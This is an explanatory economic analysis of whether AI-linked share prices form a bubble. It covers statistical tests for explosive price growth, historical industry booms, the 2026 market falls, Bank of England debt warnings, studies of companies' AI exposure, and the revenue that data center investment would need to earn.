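In this example, the $17 bubble has to grow by 8% a year if buyers are sure that it will last. If they see a 20% chance each year that it will burst and become worthless, it has to grow by 35% in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. The $33 backed by future payments grows by 5% a year. The whole price then rises by 15% in the first year and by 22% in the fifth, because the bubble makes up a growing share of it.

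Phillips, Wu and Yu designed a test for this kind of acceleration and applied it in 2011 to the Nasdaq boom of the 1990s. It uses a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity moves with another:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = a + b·xₜ₋₁ + (terms for recent price changes) + uₜ

Here xₜ is the price on day t, a is a constant, and uₜ is the part of the day's change that the equation leaves unexplained. If b is zero, the price doesn't help predict the next change, which is roughly how share prices behave most of the time. If b is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If b is positive, a higher price leads to a bigger rise, and growth is explosive. With b at 0.001 and a at zero, a $100 share tends to rise by 10 cents a day and a $200 share by 20 cents.

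The test repeats the regression many times:

1. Estimate b from an initial stretch of prices.
2. Add the next day's price, estimate b again, and continue to the end of the data.
3. After each estimate, multiply b by the number of days used so far. An explosive period starts when the result rises above a threshold and ends when it drops back below.

Phillips, Shi and Yu later extended the method to prices that go through several bubbles.

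### False alarms when volatility changes

The original thresholds assume that a share's volatility is constant, but in practice calm and turbulent periods alternate. A share that usually moves by 1% a day may start to move by 4% a day, and a few large gains in a row can then push the estimate of b above zero even if each day's direction is random. The original thresholds underestimate how often such runs occur, so the test falsely detects a bubble.

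To correct for this, Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, worked out how the test behaves when volatility changes slowly. They simulated thousands of price series without bubbles and set the threshold for the start of a bubble at about the level that one in ten of those series exceeded. They also required the result to stay above the threshold for two months, to screen out brief spikes.

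With 1,000 days of data, their threshold is about 0.69. A share reaches it if b is about 0.0007, which is equivalent to growth of roughly 19% a year. The threshold they attribute to Phillips, Wu and Yu is about 0.02, which is equivalent to growth of only 0.5% a year. This may be part of why the older test flags so many shares.

Sarkar and Wells applied both tests to the six largest technology companies and the six largest companies in chips and AI infrastructure. The table gives their results for 2022 to early 2026, with dates from the corrected test.

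| Company | Corrected test | Original test | Dates of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | Explosive | Explosive | From September 2025 |
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | From October 2025 |
| Micron | Explosive | Explosive | From October 2025 |
| Broadcom, Palantir | Explosive | Explosive | Short episodes |
| Meta, ASML | Not explosive | Explosive | Short episodes |
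| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | Not explosive | Explosive | None |
| Tesla | Not explosive | Not explosive | June 2020 to March 2021, in earlier data |

The correction cut the number of explosive shares from 11 to 6. For 2018 to 2020, it cut the number from 10 to 1, leaving only Tesla. The episodes at TSMC, Alphabet and Micron were still under way when the data ended. The corrected test found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, so by this measure the AI boom was explosive only in a few large companies. The same test dated the dot-com bubble in the index from April 1995 to September 2000.

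The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Sarkar and Wells chose the companies by their market value in March 2026, which tends to favour companies whose share prices have already soared. The test also uses a threshold that one in ten series without a bubble would exceed, so about one of 12 shares would exceed it even if none were in a bubble. Only Micron had a 95% confidence interval for the strength of the growth that Sarkar and Wells found to be entirely within the explosive range.

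The dates are uncertain too. In the paper's charts, Nvidia's episode falls between January and August 2024, a shorter period than in its text. The threshold for the end of an episode is five times the threshold for the start, so a share that settles between the two counts as entering a bubble and leaving it soon afterward. That may be why several episodes look so short.

The end of an episode also does not mean that the price collapsed. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the later of the two end dates, and the company's market value later passed $5 trillion. People who bought during the supposed bubble and held their shares for another year made money.

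### Explosive prices and explosive profits

Sarkar and Wells tested only prices. If profits grow explosively and the price-earnings ratio stays the same, the price grows explosively too. The test cannot distinguish this from a bubble unless it controls for profits.

This matters for Micron, the test's strongest case, because its profits soared too. Sarkar and Wells themselves link Micron's share price rise to a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia's to better results than investors expected.

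One remedy is to run the same regression on the price-earnings ratio. Chip companies' ratios fell by about half during the first ten months of 2026, so the test would hardly have found explosive growth in that period. But if profits were temporarily inflated, dividing prices by them would hide the bubble.

Wang and Chen propose a more general measure, the gap between the logarithm of the price and the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. For a $50 share with an estimated value of $33, the gap is about 0.4. If the estimate of long-run growth rises from 5% to 6%, the estimated value rises to $50 and the gap disappears. Every test of whether a price is too high is therefore also a test of a model of value, which the economist Eugene Fama calls the joint-test problem.

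In their own review of the evidence, Wang and Chen reached almost the opposite conclusion about where the risk lay. They saw the most bubble-like pricing in private AI developers, barely profitable AI applications and speculative data center projects, and the best support for prices at the largest listed infrastructure companies, including Nvidia, which Sarkar and Wells flagged. A test of a company's finances is closer to measuring value than a test of its price path, and a company with soaring profits can easily pass the first and fail the second.

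### What happened after other industries doubled in price

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* by searching for US industries between 1928 and 2012 whose share prices had at least doubled in two years and also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from earlier falls, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years.

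In 21 of the 40 cases, the industry crashed, meaning its shares fell by at least 40% from a high point within the next two years. The other 19 did not crash, and many kept rising. Health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for another three years.

Across all 40 cases, the average return was 7% over the next year and 0% over two years. The two-year return was about the same as the market's. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, so the losses and gains canceled out. Fama was right that a steep rise does not by itself predict unusually poor returns relative to the market, but it does predict a much higher risk of a crash, as the next table shows.

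| Gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Cases | Crashed within two years | Average two-year return above safe assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | | 14% | +21% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | +11% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 0% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | −10% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | −30% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | −28% |

The last column shows that after an industry's shares had doubled, they did on average 10% worse than safe assets over the next two years, compared with 21% better in normal times. They kept pace with the market only because the whole market did badly, so an investor who moved from the booming industry into an index fund would have done about as badly.

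These averages come from only 40 cases, and four of those were parts of the same technology boom around 2000. Even if all 40 had been independent, the true crash frequency could plausibly lie anywhere between 37% and 68%, and the overlap makes that range wider. Data from other countries support the result. Greenwood and colleagues found 107 similar booms in 31 countries, and half ended in a crash, about twice the normal rate in those countries.

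The study also explains why few people profit from spotting a bubble. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry passed the doubling test, and by then had risen another 30%. Someone who bet against the industry on the day it passed the test would first have lost a lot of money.

A crash was more likely if volatility was rising, if many companies were issuing new shares, or if prices rose fastest late in the boom or among the newest companies. Fast sales growth did not help distinguish US booms that crashed from those that did not, though it had some predictive value abroad. This weakens the defence of AI share prices based on the companies' sales, although sales growth may still make those prices more reasonable.

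### Whether AI shares met the doubling test

Large technology companies as a group almost certainly did not beat the market by 100 percentage points in two years. The Nasdaq 100 rose 130% from the end of 2022 to January 2026, only 51 points more than the S&P 500 over those three years.

Chip companies came closer. Their shares gained just over 40% in the first ten months of 2026, so they would have doubled in two years if they had gained about 43% in the previous 14 months. To beat the market by 100 percentage points as well, they needed a gain of about 64% in those 14 months, assuming the market rose 30% over the two years. That is doubtful, because the market value of Nvidia, by far the largest chip company, rose by only about 70% between January 2025, just before the DeepSeek shock, and October 6, 2026. Chip shares therefore probably belong in the 50% or 75% row of the table, where between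 a fifth and just over a third of industries crashed.

Individual companies such as Nvidia, whose share price rose about eightfold between January 2023 and November 2024, passed easily. But the crash frequencies apply to industries of at least ten companies, and almost every industry contains a few companies with very large gains.

The fall in autumn 2026 was not a crash by the study's definition either, since it was smaller than 40%. The main index of US chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Nvidia by itself had lost almost 40% by November 19.

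### The news behind the falls

The first heavy losses followed company results. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% on October 29, their worst day on record, after growth in Google's search advertising slowed. Amazon then reported a plunge in free cash flow and lower revenue than analysts had expected. Intel forecast a long slowdown in personal computer sales, and its shares lost 29% on October 30. The Nasdaq fell more than 3.5% that day as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026).

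This news was all about profits, and little of it suggested that customers had lost interest in AI. Google's advertising slowed partly because people were using its AI search mode, and its cloud revenue doubled in the same quarter. The AI boom had caused high memory prices, which were hurting Intel's customers. Earlier that week, a stock market filing by Anthropic had shown soaring revenue. The results gave investors reason to doubt that the benefits of AI would reach these companies' shareholders.

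The largest one-day fall came on November 5, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its steepest drop since April 2025, and the main chip index fell 12%. Investors feared that the new Congress and newly elected Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centers. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity planned for 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also links the fall to votes against data centers.

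The timing only partly fits this explanation. The S&P 500 rose on the day after the election, when investors already knew the result, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish that the election alone caused the drop that followed. But shares linked to data centers fell on both days. The losses on November 5 also fit a threat to data center construction. Nvidia lost 9%, its rival Advanced Micro Devices 17% and the computing-power company Nebius 15%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for data centers, lost only 2.2% each.

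A delay alone would not justify losses on that scale. If every future payment to a chip company's shareholders arrived one year late, its shares would be worth 7% less at a discount rate of 8%, and 11% less at a rate of 12%. UBS thought less than a third of one year's additions were at risk. The chip index fell 12%, so investors must have expected governments to block many projects for good, or the election must have prompted them to act on doubts they already had.

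Interest rates had been climbing since late summer, and the ten-year real yield jumped another 0.29 percentage points in mid-November. If investors raised their discount rate by the same amount, the $33 share in the earlier example would lose about 9% of its value if the increase were permanent and about 2% if it lasted only ten years. Higher rates could therefore explain anything from a small part to most of the further decline in the S&P 500 up to November 20.

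Higher rates did more damage to companies that rely on borrowing. On November 5 the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies about a 65% chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for taking on the risk. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half of its market value since October 6. For shareholders in such companies, news about financing matters as much as news about sales, because bankruptcy can make their shares worthless even if demand for computing power holds up.

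Other news concerned single companies, such as the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. On December 4, worries about OpenAI's revenue set off another fall. That revenue bears more directly on whether AI can pay for itself than anything Congress might do, since OpenAI has promised to buy large amounts of computing power. The Nasdaq closed that day 12.4% below its record. It had been nearly 12% below on November 5, so it had changed little after a month of sharp swings.

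### What a fall reveals about the earlier price

New information or a higher discount rate can lower a price that was sensible before, and both occurred in autumn 2026, so the fall in prices does not by itself show that buyers in early October paid too much. Greenwood and colleagues likewise do not treat the crashes they study as proof alone that the earlier prices were wrong.

Volatile shares also fall sharply on occasion even when fairly priced, so a large fall does not prove there was a bubble. If chip shares were fairly priced and about as volatile as the Nasdaq in 2000, with a yearly standard deviation of 45%, they would lose a quarter or more of their value in roughly one two-month period in 17. With a standard deviation of 35%, they would do so in about one in 45.

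The price falls are still evidence of a bubble. If a fall of this size is three times as likely in a bubble as in a fairly priced market, someone who had put the probability of a bubble at 50% should now raise it to 75%, and someone who had put it at 20% should raise it to about 43%. The factor of three is a guess, and people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same fall. Krugman in effect assumes a high factor when he compares the decline so far with the first stage of the dot-com bust.

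Analysts' forecasts of 2027 profits held steady in early November while share prices dropped, so the fall came almost entirely from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit. People who thought shares were overpriced had predicted this, but a higher discount rate or new doubts about profits in the 2030s would have the same effect.

Even a later collapse in profits would not settle the matter, because falling share prices can cause such a collapse. When a company that builds data centers with borrowed money loses half its market value, lenders charge it more or refuse to lend. It then buys fewer chips, and its suppliers' profits fall. Investors who sold early would seem to have foreseen the decline, though their selling helped cause it. This effect matters more than it did in 2023, when the large cloud companies paid for most of their investment from their own cash.

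Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports analysts' view that volatility had not reached the extremes of past panics, when frightened investors sold at almost any price. If they were right, November's prices were probably not absurdly low, but they may still have been too high. The size of the fall cannot rule that out, which is another reason not to treat those prices as correct.

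### The Bank of England's warning about debt

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, had called AI shares expensive long before they fell. Commons (2025) reported in *DM BRIEF* that in December 2025 the Bank judged many valuations "materially stretched", particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. By July 2026 it considered them "more stretched", according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). As with other early warnings, the timing was of little use to investors, because even after the fall, the S&P 500 was still about 6.5% higher on December 4, 2026 than at the start of the year.

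The Bank returned to the subject on November 26. It found that shares still looked too expensive on some measures despite the recent losses, and that their prices depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported. The Bank earns no fees from share sales, so it is a more neutral judge than most of the banks that defend the prices. But it has a reason to err on the side of caution, because the public blames central banks for crises they failed to foresee and soon forgets false alarms.

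The Bank of England's main concern was debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their total debts and other financial commitments exceed $4 trillion. If the Bank's figure covers the same five companies that analysts expected to make $506 billion of net profit in 2026, that is about eight years of profit at that rate.

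The $4 trillion includes both borrowing and promises to rent data centers, buy equipment or cover another company's debts if it fails. Many of these promises do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. They may pay off if AI revenue grows as planned, but outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear the losses if it does not. The Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lower their expectations.

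Debt also makes the timing of profits matter. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment would threaten financial stability if markets overvalued the returns or if profits came late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A shareholder who can wait loses a modest amount when profits arrive two years late, but a company that has to repay its bonds before then may fail.

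The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. If so, the AI boom itself caused some of the rise in rates that hurt AI shares, and faster building would lower the value of the profits it was meant to produce. This possibility also makes it harder to separate the causes of the fall.

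So far, the Bank has seen only limited effects outside the stock market. Some hedge funds, which often invest with borrowed money, made the price swings larger by selling shares to reduce their debts. The Bank warned that in a more severe fall, funds with heavy losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds. That would raise borrowing costs for governments and for companies unrelated to AI.

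## Whether investors tell companies that gain from AI from those that lose

Share prices can be too high overall and still rank companies correctly. Suppose one company is worth $20 a share and another $40. If they trade at $30 and $60, buyers of either overpay by 50%, but the ranking is right. If they trade at $40 and $20, the average price is right but the ranking is reversed. The ranking matters in takeovers paid for in shares, because the sellers swap one company's shares for another's.

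It is also easier to test than the overall level. A simple way to describe a company's return over a short period is

return = m + b·x + e

Here m is the effect of news that moves all shares, such as a change in interest rates, x is the company's exposure to AI, b is the return associated with each unit of exposure, and e is everything else. Subtracting the average return of the least exposed companies from that of the most exposed removes m, and in large groups e mostly averages out. The remaining difference shows how investors rank companies by their exposure, and we can judge that ranking by comparing it with the companies' later profits.

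### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They measured each US company's exposure through the work its employees do:

1. They took 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from a US database of occupations. An OpenAI model judged whether a tool like ChatGPT, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality.
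2. They combined the task scores into a score for each occupation.
3. They used millions of public career profiles to estimate each company's mix of occupations, which gave a score for the company.

In the revised version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) sort companies into five groups by exposure. They report that the most exposed fifth beat the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, or almost 5% in total. The gap had not been opening before the release, and by the end of March 2023 it had grown to more than 9%.

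The gap remained when the economists compared companies within the same industry and when they left out the technology sector, so investors were not simply buying technology shares. It was wider for companies whose exposure came from workers' core tasks, such as correcting errors in a proofreader's job, than for those whose exposure came from side tasks. But this is one event and one two-week window, so other news that favored companies with many office workers could have contributed.

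Profits then moved in the same direction. Through the third quarter of 2024, a company one standard deviation more exposed than average earned extra quarterly gross profit equal to 0.13% of its assets, or about $13 million for a company with $10 billion of assets. Sales at more exposed companies did not clearly grow, which Dessaint (2025) questioned in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*. Eisfeldt and her colleagues think the extra profit came from lower labor costs, since exposed companies also advertised fewer jobs.

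Competition can erase a cost saving, and investors seem to have allowed for this. Analysts' new profit forecasts implied that one standard deviation of exposure was worth 6.7% of a company's value, but share prices rose by only 1.7%.

### Whether companies that use AI became more profitable

Exposure measures what AI could do for a company. Three studies from 2026 look instead at companies that actually adopted it:

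- Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies worldwide. They paired 1,296 companies that repeatedly described using AI with similar companies in the same sector that never did.
- Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had an AI model score annual filings from 2016 to 2025 on a five-point scale, from no sign of AI use to deep integration. US law forbids materially false statements in these filings.
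- Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured investment by the number of employees with AI skills. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, gives the size of the productivity gain they found.

| Study | Profit | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Guerrini, after ChatGPT's release | Profit margin 2.2 points higher | Revenue per employee grew 1.6 points a year faster |
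| Yu and colleagues, technology companies | Margin of 14.4% with no AI use, 12.4% with use in some products, 17.4% with deep integration | No clear difference in revenue per employee |
| Babina and colleagues | No figure | Gain of about 1 point a year in recent years, none over the previous decade |

The two gains that Rice and Guerrini find are only marginally significant. The margin could plausibly have risen by 4.5 points or not at all, and adopters' margins were already moving differently from other companies' before they adopted AI. The slowdown in hiring is more certain, with annual employment growth slowing by about 0.7 percentage points. This fits Eisfeldt and her colleagues' view that the early gains come from using less labor.

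The dip in the middle of the profit margins that Yu and colleagues report could mean that companies pay for new software and training before they see a benefit. But their figures compare different companies, and more profitable ones may find it easier to adopt AI. The same problem affects their finding on share prices. Technology companies that use AI more deeply have a higher market value relative to their assets, yet they don't produce more revenue per employee. Investors may have been paying for gains that had not yet arrived, or fast-growing companies may have adopted AI sooner.

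Executives are more positive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them and found productivity gains that varied by sector, though managers who chose to invest in AI have a reason to view the results favorably. Part of the disagreement also comes from measurement. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) points out that data on which firms invent AI, use it or are merely seen to benefit from it can lead to different conclusions.

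Together, these studies suggest that investors in late 2022 were right about the direction of AI's effect on companies, but the gains are still too small and uncertain to show whether they also judged its size correctly.

### Shares that rise when people use more AI

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) use share prices to infer which companies stand to gain from AI. They had records of 380 trillion tokens that customers bought between January 2024 and April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 AI models. They built an index of AI use from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users, and measured how closely each company's share price moved with it.

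The 20% of companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use went on to outperform the bottom 20% by 0.6 percentage points a week, which would compound to about 37% over a year. Controlling for the rise in chip shares reduced the gap to 0.35 points a week.

If investors had ranked companies correctly at the start, a gap this large should not have followed, unless the favored shares were also far riskier. Investors may have learned slowly which companies would benefit, or they may have bid up the same favored shares too far. The data are not enough to separate these explanations. The data also cover little more than two years and only about 2% of the world's AI use, with developers overrepresented.

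The favored shares also beat the others by 1.7% in the five days around major model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia or the S&P 500 around such releases, which suggests that AI news moves share prices relative to one another more than it moves the market as a whole.

Borri and colleagues' ranking has little in common with one based on tasks. When they converted it into scores for occupations, existing measures of what AI can technically do explained less than 2% of the differences. Share prices of companies with a lot of analytical work, which counts as highly exposed under Eisfeldt and colleagues' method, tended to move less with AI use. In late 2022 investors rewarded companies whose employees' work AI could do, but by 2024 to 2026 they no longer did so consistently.

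### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025 because investors feared that DeepSeek's cheap model would reduce demand for chips. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centers fell too, with Vistra down 28% and Constellation Energy down 21%. Shares in some companies that could use cheaper AI rose, with Apple up 3% and the software company Salesforce up 4%.

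This ranking was coherent, because if AI needs less hardware, hardware suppliers lose and companies that use AI gain. But most of the information was not new. DeepSeek had published its training cost in December, at about $5.6 million for the final run, excluding earlier research and experiments. It had released its R1 reasoning model a week before the fall. The change around January 27 was in public attention, as DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States.

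Investors also had to guess how much more AI people would use once it became cheaper. When each task needs a tenth as much computing power, spending on chips falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks.

AI use grew fast enough that Nvidia's quarterly data center sales more than doubled in the year to July 2026. One reason is the spread of AI agents, whose share of the tokens in Borri and colleagues' data rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026.

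The fear that cheap models would shrink the chip market was therefore wrong, at least for the next year and a half. This does not prove Nvidia's share price before the shock was right. The company was worth about $3.5 trillion then and $3.6 trillion on November 19, 2026, although its sales had risen a lot.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

A year later, investors sold shares in companies that use AI. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, covering tasks such as contract review, sales and data analysis. On February 3, the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4%. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell almost 20%, and those of Thomson Reuters, a legal and news publisher, fell 16%.

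The index fell again the next day, its sixth loss in a row. By then it had lost about $830 billion in value since January 28, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. The losing streak began before Anthropic released the plug-ins, so the release cannot explain all of it. S&P Global reports that a broader index of North American software shares was down more than 20% for the year by February 6, while the S&P 500 was flat.

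Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* describes the plug-ins as free, file-based tools that ran in a test version of Cowork for Mac computers. Though modest, they showed that an AI developer could compete directly with the companies that build products on its models. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so they also lose revenue if AI agents replace some of those employees.

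The first losses followed this logic, since shares in companies close to legal work fell much further than the index. Investors then sold less selectively. Fortune (2026) reports that the selling spread to IT service companies in India, the London Stock Exchange Group, and the lenders and private equity firms that had financed software companies. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson said, "We start with just selling off software, now we're selling everything." More than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to distressed prices in four weeks.

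Investors were selling shares in cloud companies because AI might not be profitable, and in software companies because AI might replace them. Both fears can be right, although Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw a contradiction and Dubach writes that both cannot be true. AI could be good enough to take software companies' customers while strong competition leaves AI companies little profit. The two fears are hard to combine only if AI fails because too few people use it.

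A small change in expectations could also justify a large fall. According to Dubach, a leading software fund fell 32% from its peak in September 2025. The $33 share from the earlier examples would fall by the same percentage if investors came to believe there was a 1.3% chance each year that AI would destroy the company's business.

### How software companies did afterward

Salesforce and ServiceNow, two large sellers of business software that customers rent over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS), reported strong results in August. Sirois (2026), in *AI Isn't Eating SaaS*, wrote that the results countered the fear that AI would hurt such companies, but asked whether the relief would last. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off in software shares a "misguided panic" that had hit resilient companies.

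By October 6 software shares had reached their highest level of the year. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes this to a sharp rise in profit forecasts and cites several analysts who considered fears of AI disruption largely overstated. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that one software fund had gained 41% since April. A 41% gain makes up for a 29% loss, so it would not quite reverse a 32% fall.

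These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI would ruin software companies within months. They are much weaker evidence against a 1.3% yearly risk, which is compatible with many good years before a bad one. Investors who sold in February may have been right that software companies had become riskier, even if they misjudged the speed of the change. Still, it is hard to explain a fall of about a third and a recovery of most of it within eight months by changes in long-run prospects alone.

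### A scenario that moved share prices

In late February the research firm Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which many well-paid office workers lose their jobs to AI, causing mortgage defaults and a stock market crash. Millions of people saw it online. On February 23 it contributed to a fall in the S&P 500, though investors were also reacting to news about tariffs that day. Shares in IBM and the software company Datadog fell, while those in the grocery chain Kroger and the household goods maker Clorox rose.

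Citrini's scenario was an argument about the future and contained no new company results. Such an argument can reasonably change prices if investors had overlooked the risk it describes, but fears of AI replacing office workers were already widespread, and software shares had been falling for weeks. The reaction suggests that investors had no firm estimate of the risk and adjusted their views to what others were reading.

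Nobody can yet say whether the scenario is wrong about 2028. Employment at large US companies has not collapsed so far. Yu and colleagues found no large fall in headcount in data up to 2025, although several companies announced big layoffs in early 2026 and blamed AI.

IBM shows how unstable the ranking was. In Eisfeldt and her colleagues' 2023 study, it had the highest exposure to AI among the largest US companies, and exposed companies generally gained. In February 2026, investors treated the same exposure as a threat. By August, Henriques was citing IBM as an example of a company thriving with AI.

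### AI washing

Investors can also misjudge companies that exaggerate how much a product or business depends on AI, a practice called AI washing. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would move into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. It sold its shoe business in May and renamed itself Smartbird in June, when its shares jumped again. During the dot-com boom, companies added ".com" to their names for similar reasons.

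The shares rose sevenfold before the company had an AI business, which shows that some buyers were paying for the AI label. A plan to enter a new business is not necessarily deceptive, and the shares may have been worth more after the announcement. The case is weak evidence about large companies, because a few enthusiastic buyers can move the share price of a $21 million company.

AI patents take more effort to obtain than a new name, but share prices barely moved when companies announced them. The shares then earned unusually high returns of about 5% a year for roughly three years. If these patterns are typical, investors overreact to AI claims that are easy to make and underreact to evidence that is harder to produce.

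In Yu and colleagues' 2025 data, 18% of S&P 500 companies showed no sign of using AI, and 21% used it in production or had integrated it deeply. The other 61% described plans, trials or limited uses without tying them to financial results. Such descriptions can be true and still encourage investors to expect too much. Investors may also expect too much when a company attributes layoffs to AI but would have cut the jobs anyway, because they may count the savings as proof that its AI works.

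Enforcement has dealt mostly with clear falsehoods. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed its first penalties for AI washing, fining two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for misrepresenting their use of AI. In June 2024 it brought fraud charges against the founder of Joonko, a private company that claimed to use AI for hiring. In January 2025 it brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company, over claims about its AI system for taking restaurant orders. These few cases show that false claims occur, but not how much they have raised share prices in general.

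### How much investors distinguished between companies

The record is best where AI already brought in sales. Investors rewarded chip suppliers whose profits then soared, and the price gap after ChatGPT's release pointed in the same direction as later profits. Investors had much more trouble with companies that AI could either help or replace. Their reactions to software shares changed direction repeatedly:

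| News about AI | Reaction | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, late 2022 | Information and computing companies rose | AI makes employees more productive |
| DeepSeek's cheap model, January 2025 | Salesforce rose 4% | AI becomes a cheaper input |
| Anthropic's plug-ins, February 2026 | Software index fell nearly 4% in a day | AI replaces software |
| Strong results and higher forecasts, April to October 2026 | A software fund rose 41% | AI helps software companies, or replaces them slowly |

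The first three reactions were all to better or cheaper AI, and each is defensible by itself. But the value of this group of companies swings by about a third depending on which argument is popular, so investors cannot yet rank them with confidence. Investors distinguished suppliers from other companies reasonably well, but were much worse at judging which companies using AI would keep their customers.

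## Whether AI companies can earn enough to repay the investment

AI developers may win customers from software companies and still be a poor investment if customers as a whole pay too little to cover the cost of the data centers. How much customers need to pay depends mainly on what the equipment costs, how long it lasts and what return investors require.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

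Suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts L years and brings in the same amount of cash, A, at the end of each year. Investors earn a yearly return of r if the discounted cash adds up to the cost:

K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)^L

Solving for A gives

A = rK/(1 − (1 + r)^−L)

If a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, it needs $20 billion of cash a year just to recover the cost, or $26.4 billion to earn a 10% annual return as well. If half of its sales revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, it needs sales of about $53 billion a year to earn that return.

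Analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $760 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. The table shows the yearly sales needed to earn 10% on that sum.

| Life of the equipment | Cash needed per year | Sales needed if 30% is left after running costs | If 50% is left | If 70% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $306bn | $1,020bn | $610bn | $440bn |
| 5 years | $200bn | $670bn | $400bn | $290bn |
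| 6 years | $175bn | $580bn | $350bn | $250bn |
| 10 years | $124bn | $410bn | $250bn | $180bn |

The central figure of $400 billion in required sales is somewhat too high for the actual mix of assets. If 40% of the money went into buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the figure would fall to about $310 billion. Some of the spending, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, is also unrelated to AI.

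Delays raise the sales needed to recover the investment. If a data center opens a year late and its chips still become obsolete on the original date, the owner has four years instead of five to earn the money back, and the sales needed per $100 billion rise from $53 billion to $69 billion.

The $400 billion also covers only the assets bought in 2026. If the five companies spent $760 billion every year, by the fifth year they would have five years' worth of equipment in use, and sales would have to reach about $2 trillion a year.

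### What customers paid for AI in 2026

The two largest independent developers earned far less than that. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, Xinhua reports. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Their combined $118 billion is about 30% of the $400 billion needed for one year's investment and about 6% of the $2 trillion.

This comparison leaves out a lot of AI revenue. Microsoft sells AI features in its office software, and Google and Meta use AI to sell more advertising, but outsiders cannot easily separate that income from the rest. Adding the cloud companies' reported sales would count some money twice, because developers pay their cloud bills with money from their own customers.

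Anthropic's accounts suggest that the 50% assumption is reasonable. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, and its operating profit before certain costs, such as pay in shares, was another 19 cents. At most 67 cents therefore went to Anthropic's profit and the owners of the equipment it used. If electricity and data center staff cost 17 of those cents, 50 cents would be left to repay the investment.

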